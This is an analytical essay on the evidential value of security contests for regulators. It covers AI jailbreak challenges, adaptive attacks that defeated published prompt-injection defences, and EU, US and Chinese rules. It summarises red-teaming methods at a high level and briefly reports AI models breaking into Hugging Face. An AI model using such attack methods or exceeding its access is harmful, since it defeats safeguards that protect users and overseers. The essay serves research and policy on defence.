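*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier private test in which 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype of the defence for rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, which here meant a single method that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a more usable version.

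Anthropic then put that version online for a week as a challenge with eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons that the system was supposed to block. By its account, 339 people took part and sent more than 300,000 messages over an estimated 3,700 hours. The defence held for about five days. Four people passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the winners $55,000.

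The rule of three would have been a fair guide to this outcome if applied to people. No successes among 183 participants gives an upper limit of 1.6% per person, which allows for five or six successes among 339 people. The private result was therefore compatible with a public break, even without the change of version. But the rule would have been badly misleading if applied to messages. If nobody had got through, 300,000 failures would have given a limit of one in 100,000 per message, but someone with a universal jailbreak can use it again and again.

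The challenge also gave a rough measure of effort, which contests seldom do. Participants spent about 925 hours in total for each person who finished. The winners may have needed far less time, and anyone who learned the universal method would need hardly any. Still, a defence that takes a crowd hundreds of hours per success is much stronger than one that can be broken in minutes, and a report of "broken" or "unbroken" would not show this difference.

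For the second test, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues examined 12 defences that other researchers had already published against jailbreaks or prompt injections (*The Attacker Moves Second*, October 2025). The developers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, usually because they had tested with a fixed set of known attacks or with methods that weren't designed for that defence.

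Nasr and colleagues tailored their attacks to each defence. Their automated methods all propose a batch of attacks, score how close each one came to succeeding, and use the best to produce the next batch. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. The researchers also ran a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and together the contestants got past every defence they faced.

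The original near-zero rates may have been accurate for the attacks in those tests. But they were a poor guide to how a defence would perform after publication, when people normally study it and design attacks against it.

The 90% figure isn't a forecast either, because the attackers knew how each defence worked and could make many attempts. A criminal who sends a single email has neither advantage. A defence that forces an attacker to try hundreds of times may still be worth having, especially if the company watches for repeated failures and blocks the people behind them.

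### How long does a result hold?

Even a thorough test applies only to the version that people attacked. If each update to a product has a 2% chance of introducing an exploitable flaw, the chance that a year of weekly updates introduces none is 0.98⁵², or about 35%. The 2% is illustrative, but software such as LiteLLM changes often enough for a small risk per update to add up quickly. A test result would stay valid for longer on a printer that gets two updates a year, at least until attackers improved.

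Updates can also make an old result too pessimistic. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the successful attacks from their contest, the attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% of the time on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Anyone who judged the newer model by the older one's result would have overestimated the attacks' success rate almost threefold.

Part of that fall may reflect the age of the attacks. Contestants developed some of them against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which raises that model's failure rate. If new attackers designed attacks for Gemini 3 Pro, its failure rate would probably rise. The comparison is good evidence that old attacks work much less often after a model update, but weaker evidence of how much safer the new model is against new attacks.

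Customers may not know that a contest result no longer applies to the product they use. A program on someone's own computer has a version number, which they can compare with the one in a contest log. But a company that hosts a model can change the model, its instructions or the filters around it without the customer installing anything. An attack success rate for such a product needs a date and a description of the whole set-up.

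### AI has made searching cheaper

Attackers can also improve while the product stays the same. Childs told Security Point Break that the rise in entries for Berlin was "the direct result of researchers using AI tools" to find bugs and write the registration documents. If AI makes the paperwork easier, more people will enter, so the rise doesn't by itself show that researchers are finding more flaws.

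Trend Micro has more detail from a researcher who asked contestants about their use of language models while helping to disclose some of the AI bugs. All of them had used one at some stage. Nearly everyone used one for the paper that must accompany an exploit, and teams who didn't speak English found it useful for translation. Many used coding agents to look for bugs, but the agents produced a lot of false alarms. Some teams mainly wanted help with the exploit itself, particularly with hiding it from security software.

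The contest also had more withdrawals than the organisers expected. This may be because AI had helped people submit findings that didn't hold up, but Trend Micro declines to speculate. In the researcher's experience, coding agents searched code with fairly crude methods and were useful mostly because they were fast. Speed alone can make an old null result less reassuring, because a search that took a month in 2024 may now take a few days, and more people can try it.

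The AI Cyber Challenge provides more systematic evidence. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran this two-year contest, in which teams built systems to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. The results of the final came out at DEF CON in August 2025. According to *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (DARPA, 2025), the seven finalists' systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost was about $152 per task.

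When organisers plant the flaws, they know which ones the searchers missed, which Pwn2Own's organisers can't know. The systems together found roughly 80% of the planted flaws. They would therefore miss a single flaw of similar difficulty about 20% of the time, so someone who was 90% sure that a product had one such flaw should be about 64% sure after the systems searched it and found nothing. Real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones, though, and the contest didn't require the kind of full exploit that wins at Pwn2Own.

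Newer figures suggest that people are finding flaws much faster. Muncaster cites Google data showing that the number of flaws disclosed each month doubled from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,477 in July. Half of the flaws that Google considered likely AI discoveries let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the rest. Attackers are also exploiting more flaws, about 18 a month so far in 2026, up from 10.5 a month the year before. AI may not account for the whole increase, and separate research cited by Muncaster found that attackers had exploited only 1% of AI-discovered flaws.

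None of the Berlin contestants Trend Micro spoke to reported using Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations in April. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI (June 2026) concluded that the model was a real advance in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but that its practical benefit for finding them was unclear. A product that survived Berlin in May had therefore faced people using ordinary AI tools rather than the strongest available. Trend Micro expects next year's contestants to bring their own bug-finding systems.

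## Could regulators rely on contest results?

A regulator could reasonably open an investigation because of a contest result, or use one to disprove a specific claim about a product. No contest so far has produced records good enough to justify approving a product. Governments have mostly used these events to learn about attacks and to build their own tests. The clearest case of an official decision following a public hacking event involved voting machines, and the state ran its own tests before acting.

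### What governments have done with the results

CAISI calls red-teaming competitions "a valuable tool for improving and assessing the security of frontier models" (the most advanced models). It helped design the analysis of Gray Swan's later contest and receives the data, including participants' attack strategies, to improve its own measurements. Three CAISI staff members and two from the UK AI Security Institute wrote the paper with Dziemian and colleagues.

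The UK institute also helped to judge the 2025 contest. Gray Swan (2025) announced the American institute as co-judge on 2 April, four days before the contest closed. Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming* promised the ten participants with the most successful attacks fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK institute, so the event also served as recruitment. CAISI praised a research method, and it has no power to approve or ban a model.

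The effect of the 2023 DEF CON data, which went to the White House science office and the Congressional AI Caucus, is harder to trace. Crouse reported that August that the office's director, Arati Prabhakar, was working towards an executive order based on the results. President Biden signed an order on AI in October. The order directed NIST to develop "rigorous standards for extensive red-team testing", according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024). That instruction would have made sense whatever the contestants had found, so the event may have helped to popularise red-teaming without its findings having much influence. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

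A NIST-backed exercise in 2024 produced findings that the public never saw. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes an online round in which 457 participants tried to get harmful advice from a meal planner, mistakes from a travel adviser and spoilers from a film and television guide. At a security conference that October, testers chosen from the 30 highest scorers attacked office software that four AI developers had submitted.

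The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* says that testers found 139 new ways to break the systems, and that the report stayed unpublished for political reasons. A participant's blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), confirms that the report never came out. The participant notes that this was in January 2025, when the administration changed, but doesn't state a conclusion. The timing suggests a political motive but doesn't establish one. Kennedy and colleagues still refer to an "undisclosed" government partner for the October exercise, whereas The Decoder names NIST.

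Singapore has put its results to more practical use. In late 2024 its media regulator, IMDA, held a challenge on bias across nine countries and languages. Kennedy and colleagues write that the data helped build new benchmarks, which the government is developing further. Some of them work for IMDA or for Humane Intelligence, which helped run all three events, so this is the organisers' own assessment.

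Politicians also hear about security research that did not come from contests. Damion Shelton, chairman of the American robot maker Agility Robotics, told a Senate subcommittee that two papers on a Chinese humanoid robot had found a flaw that allowed remote takeover and a mechanism that kept sending data to a remote server. Alias Robotics' *Our research on humanoid robot security made it to the U.S. Senate* quotes his testimony. Alias Robotics did the research and sells security products, and Shelton's company competes with Chinese manufacturers. The flaws may be as serious as he said, but a regulator would also want to hear about them from an independent source.

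### How DEF CON affected Virginia's voting machines

At DEF CON in July 2017, visitors to an exhibit called the Voting Village attacked voting machines. Most were direct recording electronic machines (DREs), which record votes on a touchscreen. The models Virginia used left no paper record. On 8 September, about two months before a state election, Virginia's State Board of Elections voted to withdraw all the state's DREs.

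Virginia's elections commissioner told members of Congress what happened in his state after the event (Cortés (2017), in *Congressional Election Security Task Force Testimony*). His chief information officer told him that an attendee had posted the password for a system in use in Virginia. Cortés then asked the state's IT agency to test the five types of DRE voting machine still in use. Local officials lent four of them, but the state couldn't get the fifth because its manufacturer refused to supply one and couldn't be legally compelled to. Cortés also asked whether the agency would vouch for the machines' results if somebody challenged an election, and it wouldn't do so without qualification.

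DEF CON therefore drew attention to the problem, and the state's own tests supplied most of the evidence. Election Academy's *Virginia Decertifies DRE Machines* (2017) reproduces a passage from the elections department's report to the board that mentions the event. But the department also quoted the IT agency's conclusion that every device the agency tested posed "material risks" to the election. The full test results stayed confidential, according to *State Board of Elections Decertifies DRE Voting Machines*, a notice from the Virginia Association of Counties (VACo).

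Virginia was already phasing out the machines. It had banned new purchases in 2007. In 2015 it withdrew one model, the WINVote, after a test in which an IT employee with no experience of voting equipment manipulated one from an office down the hall. No hacking event prompted that test. In a letter to the board, Verified Voting (2017), a group that campaigns for secure elections, cited many earlier studies that had found flaws in the state's DREs. WhoWhatWhy's *Virginia Says "No" to Touchscreen Voting* reports that the law already required the remaining machines to be removed by 2020, so DEF CON brought their removal forward by three years at most.

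The decision was also easier than a similar one would be for most AI products. The machines kept no paper record, so nobody could check a suspicious result afterwards, and vendors had enough replacements in stock. The change affected 22 localities by the department's count and about 30 by Cortés's. A regulator that ordered a popular AI model off the market would disrupt far more people, and the replacement might have the same weakness.

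### China's rules

China's government treats knowledge of software flaws as a state resource. Chinese teams were among the most successful at Pwn2Own until 2018, when the authorities stopped them from travelling to foreign contests. A domestic contest, the Tianfu Cup, began that November, and one contestant demonstrated an attack on the iPhone there. Patrick Howell O'Neill reported in MIT Technology Review in 2021 that Chinese intelligence had used the exploit to spy on Uyghurs before Apple fixed the flaw.

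Chinese rules that took effect in September 2021 require companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. They also forbid anyone to give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A Chinese researcher who handed an exploit to Trend Micro, as Pwn2Own requires, would probably break these rules. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months. An Alibaba engineer had found a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging program, and the company had told the developers but, in the ministry's view, had not informed the government promptly.

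These rules weaken the evidence available to other governments. Surviving Pwn2Own is weaker evidence that a product is secure when one of the world's strongest groups of researchers hardly takes part. The rules also show the danger of compulsory early reporting, which gives a government a collection of unrepaired flaws that its own hackers could use or foreign spies could steal.

### What the law requires in late 2026

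Neither European Union law nor the main US state laws on frontier models require a public contest. *Article 55* of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. Their developers must evaluate them, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". *Recital 114*, part of the Act's explanatory text, states that this testing can be internal or independent and external.

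The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives the details for general-purpose AI (GPAI). CSET describes it as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the Act. Companies that sign it promise evaluations that are reproducible and valid inside and outside the test. They also agree to use qualified external evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or they can't find any despite an early search. A doctorate or three years of relevant work would typically qualify someone for an evaluation team. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, including design and analysis. The main waves of Gray Swan's later contest lasted two weeks in total, and entrants needed no qualifications.

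Contests fit better in another part of the Code, which gives bug bounties and "community-driven model evaluations" as examples of ways to monitor a model after release. A contest's subject also matters, because the Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A contest in which an agent leaks one user's email doesn't directly test any of them. Anthropic's public challenge on chemical weapons questions was smaller but is much closer to what the Act is about.

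On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for models with systemic risk.

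The EU AI Office will need outside evidence. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that after two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

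The Cyber Resilience Act covers digital products more generally. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page lists the deadlines: an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, a full notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, states that the duty also applies to organisations that support open-source software, to the extent that they help develop the product. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, confirms that the reporting website is running.

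A contest entry doesn't trigger this duty. Under the text of the Act published by the Council of the EU, flaws found in good-faith testing, without malicious intent, should not be subject to mandatory notification, though anyone may report them voluntarily. If the rules had applied in 2025, Microsoft would not have had to report Khoa's SharePoint hack in May. Its 24-hour deadline would have started in July, when it learned of the attacks.

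The Act also covers severe incidents, and one of the Council of the EU's examples is an attacker who puts malicious code into a manufacturer's update channel. Attackers did something very similar to LiteLLM in 2026. The EU may therefore hear about a break-in that no contest would have tested, but not about a flaw that a contestant has just demonstrated.

Manufacturers notify national response teams and ENISA through a system that the Act requires to keep notifications confidential, although Brombach (2026) writes in *CRA Reporting* that manufacturers must publish a report. A team can delay passing on a notification while a repair is under way. The EU has not adopted the broadest feature of China's rules, the duty to report flaws that nobody has exploited, but its reporting system will still hold details of some flaws before vendors fix them.

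California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, including any part outside evaluators played. They must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours. California's definition of an incident mostly depends on actual harm, stolen model weights or a loss of control, so a contestant's jailbreak wouldn't normally count.

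### Prompting an investigation

The evidence a regulator needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If an investigation has a probability p of finding a problem that needs action, and acting on it would prevent damage worth B, the investigation is worthwhile when p × B is greater than its cost. An investigation that costs €100,000 and could prevent €10 million in damage is worthwhile if p is above 1%. A single reproduced attack on a widely used product easily puts p above that level, and a detailed report that nobody has yet reproduced might too.

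A regulator would need more than a headline that hackers broke a product, because it wouldn't know which version to obtain or what to look for. It would at least need the preconditions of the attack, which Pwn2Own's organisers have but don't publish straight away. It would also need the power to obtain the product. Virginia lacked that power, but the AI Office can demand documents and access to models.

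But regulators shouldn't wait for a contest. The WINVote case began with complaints about old machines and a routine review. Contestants attack what the organisers choose, and nobody has offered a prize for breaking the software a hospital bought from a small supplier.

### Checking a company's claim

A contest can disprove a security claim more easily than it can confirm one. If a company advertises that strangers can't make its coding agent run commands without permission, one reproduced exploit in the advertised configuration disproves the claim. A promise of "industry-leading security" is too vague for any contest result to confirm or disprove, so a regulator should first make the company say what it means.

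Claims about rates need more care. Suppose a company states that no more than 1% of prompt injections succeed against its assistant, and contestants succeed ten times in 200 attempts. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of ten or more successes would be less than one in 10,000 if the attempts were independent and resembled the attacks in the company's claim. If all ten were variations on one participant's idea, they would amount to little more than a single finding. The company could also reply that it meant attacks by ordinary criminals, who are less skilled than contestants. The claim therefore has to include a threat model before anyone can test it.

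California's law gives contest results some legal weight, because it forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. A contest result could show that a statement was false. A regulator would also need the company's internal tests to show that the company had no reasonable basis for the statement when it made it.

### Comparing products for procurement

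CAISI suggests that contests and security benchmarks can help users understand the risks of models they might adopt. The differences between models in Gray Swan's results were large enough that a government department could reasonably have used them to rule out the weakest models for an agent that reads email from strangers. Comparing Pwn2Own wins, or success rates from two separate contests, would be a serious mistake.

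For a closer choice, the department would need a contest in which the organisers assign attackers to products at random and give everyone the same number of hours. It should count attackers who succeed, rather than attempts, because one person's attempts resemble each other. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of attackers needed per product, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level:

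n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If 20% of attackers can break one product and 40% can break the other, a comparison needs about 80 attackers per product to detect the difference. If the shares are 20% and 25%, it needs about 1,100, more than twice the number of people in Gray Swan's later contest. Small differences in security are therefore too expensive for most buyers to measure this way. A buyer that can't tell two products apart would do better to spend the money on testing its own set-up, including the extensions and permissions its staff will use.

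### Setting a test standard

Contests are useful for developing a standard because they supply attacks that experts hadn't thought of and show where existing tests are too easy. Singapore's benchmarks use contest results in this way, and CAISI plans to do the same with Gray Swan's data. Neither use depends on attacks succeeding at the same rate outside the contest.

It would be a mistake for regulators to base next year's pass mark on last year's attacks. *Article 55* calls for "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but those two aims conflict because a fixed list of attacks is easy to standardise but soon out of date. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues examined had looked excellent against older or poorly matched attacks, but performed worse against attacks tailored to them.

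A standard can avoid some of this conflict by fixing the procedure instead of the attacks. It could require, for example, that testers know how the defence works, get 200 hours each and access to the current model, and report the success rate after one, ten and 100 attempts. The Code already does part of this by requiring evaluators to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it, and to test the model with the kinds of tools it will have once it is in use.

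### Granting or refusing approval

If regulators had refused to approve any model that someone had broken, they would have excluded all 22 models in Gray Swan's 2025 contest. Approving any product that survived a contest would reward companies whose products attract few attackers. Under that rule, Oracle's database would have passed in May and failed in October.

A contest finding can still justify temporarily refusing approval. The attack would have to work on the version the company plans to sell, in its normal configuration, and cause serious harm that no other safeguard prevents. If a repair is available, waiting for it causes few problems.

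When the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full in December 2027, products will have to be free of known exploitable vulnerabilities when manufacturers put them on the market. A Pwn2Own win is good evidence that a product has such a vulnerability, although it doesn't trigger the duty to report exploited vulnerabilities. Vendors may therefore argue more about whether a contest attack would work "under practical operational conditions".

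To approve a product, a regulator needs evidence about things a contest doesn't measure, such as who would attack the product and how quickly the company would notice. Under the Code, developers themselves decide whether a model's risks are acceptable and then justify the decision to the AI Office. They must include a safety margin for tests that understate the danger and for safeguards that people get around. A contest can help set that margin. Anthropic's public challenge produced a universal jailbreak after its private test had found none, so a developer with only the private result would have needed a large margin.

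### The record a regulator would need

Organisers already collect much of the necessary information, but no single event collects all of it.

| Item | What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Exact release and dates of testing | Nobody knows which product the result applies to |
| Configuration | Settings, tools, filters, model instructions | A weak set-up passes for a weak model, or the reverse |
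| Attempts | Every try, with repeats marked | The success rate has no clear denominator |
| Hours | Time per person, including preparation | A quick break looks the same as a month's work |
| Skill | Relevant experience and past results | A null result may mean only that beginners tried |
| Judging errors | Wrong acceptances and rejections in a checked sample | A faulty judge can create or hide successes |
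| Failures | Failed, withdrawn and rejected entries, with reasons | The product looks weaker or stronger than it is |
| Funding | Sponsors, prizes and who chose the targets | Readers can't allow for conflicts of interest |
| Repair date | When the fix was ready and when users had it | A solved problem looks current, or an open one looks solved |

Pwn2Own's papers cover the version and preconditions well, and Gray Swan's logs cover attempts. The biggest gap is the number of hours contestants spent. An organiser can estimate time spent on a contest website from activity, but would have to ask contestants, including those who gave up, how long they prepared, and some would exaggerate or forget.

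When few attacks are judged successful, an auditor can check all of them by hand for judging errors. In Gray Swan's later contest, that would have meant examining about 60 attacks on Claude Opus 4.5. Testing the judge on failed attacks alone would be an inefficient way to rule out false successes, because by the rule of three it takes about 3,000 error-free checks to show that a judge wrongly accepts fewer than one failed attack in 1,000. A smaller sample of attacks judged to have failed would still help to find successes that the judge missed.

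Only part of the record has to be public. The organiser could give the regulator the exploit and the attackers' names in confidence, and publish the rest once a fix has reached users.

### Legal protection for participants

Contestants have the organiser's permission to attack a product, but only within the rules. That permission may not protect someone who finds a flaw while preparing, misses the registration deadline and then reports it. Researchers who fear a lawsuit or losing their account are likely to report less, so regulators would see fewer flaws even though the products were no safer.

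Companies that sign the Code promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse private data, endanger public safety or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. This limit is much shorter than Pwn2Own's 90 days, and may suit a misleading claim about a model's behaviour better than a flaw in software that millions of customers have to update.

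The promise applies to evaluators, and it is unclear whether it covers a stranger who enters a contest or tests a chatbot at home. The text from the Council of the EU encourages member states to adopt guidelines against prosecuting security researchers in general and to exempt them from civil liability. Member states don't have to do either, so a researcher's legal position still depends on the country.

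American protection for researchers is also incomplete. Since 2022 the Justice Department has had a policy of not charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law, but companies can still sue them. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against a copyright exemption for research on generative AI, partly because the researchers' main problem was companies closing their accounts, which copyright law doesn't control. A regulator could help by making companies accept any contest's good-faith participants on the Code's terms and by receiving reports directly. Confidentiality agreements should have an exception for such reports, because otherwise the regulator would know no more than the public about a case like the withdrawn WhatsApp entry.

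### Training to the contest

If contest results affected approval or government contracts, developers would have a strong reason to train their models to do well in the contest. Some of this training is desirable, since the point of finding an attack is to stop it from working. But a model can learn to resist the particular attacks collected in a contest and still be vulnerable to slightly different ones.

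Signatories to the Code agree not to train models on external evaluators' test data without permission. A contest organiser may well give that permission, as Gray Swan does when it gives developers the attacks on their own models. A complete ban on such training would protect the test but leave users exposed to known attacks.

An organiser could instead split the attacks, give the developer one half and keep the other secret. Suppose both halves succeed 40% of the time before the developer retrains the model, and afterwards the released attacks succeed 5% of the time and the secret ones 30%. The model has become somewhat safer, but most of the improvement on the released half doesn't carry over to other attacks. The organiser would have to split the attacks by method or by participant, because a random split would put close copies of the same attack in both halves and make the retraining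 look more effective than it was. The secret half would also become less useful with each test, because developers can learn from their scores, so the organiser would need to add new attacks regularly.

### Public contests or confidential experts?

Supporters of mandatory public contests could point to the unpublished 2024 report. A government or company that controls the results can keep them from the people at risk, but it would find it hard to silence hundreds of contestants. A public contest also brings in people a small expert team would lack, such as the Khmer speakers in Singapore's 2026 challenge. A legal requirement would also stop companies with weak products from staying away.

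The case for confidential expert testing is strongest for the most dangerous subjects. A public contest on biological weapons could spread the information that the safeguards are meant to protect. The Code also provides for experts under contract to access a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, which companies could not sensibly give to an anonymous crowd. The experts' hours and qualifications are easy to record. If the law required a contest, it might also become a formality, with modest prizes and few serious entrants, that companies could then advertise as proof of safety.

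Confidential testing is a better basis for approval decisions than public contests, because those decisions depend on equal effort, deep access and a complete record. Compulsory contests would be expensive and would produce evidence too weak to support approval. Regulators should keep the test methods secret but publish their conclusions. Virginia kept its detailed test results private but announced which machines it was withdrawing and why. A law could go further by setting the publication date before testing begins, so that neither the company nor a new administration could quietly drop the conclusions. Public contests could remain voluntary, and the regulator could investigate any findings.
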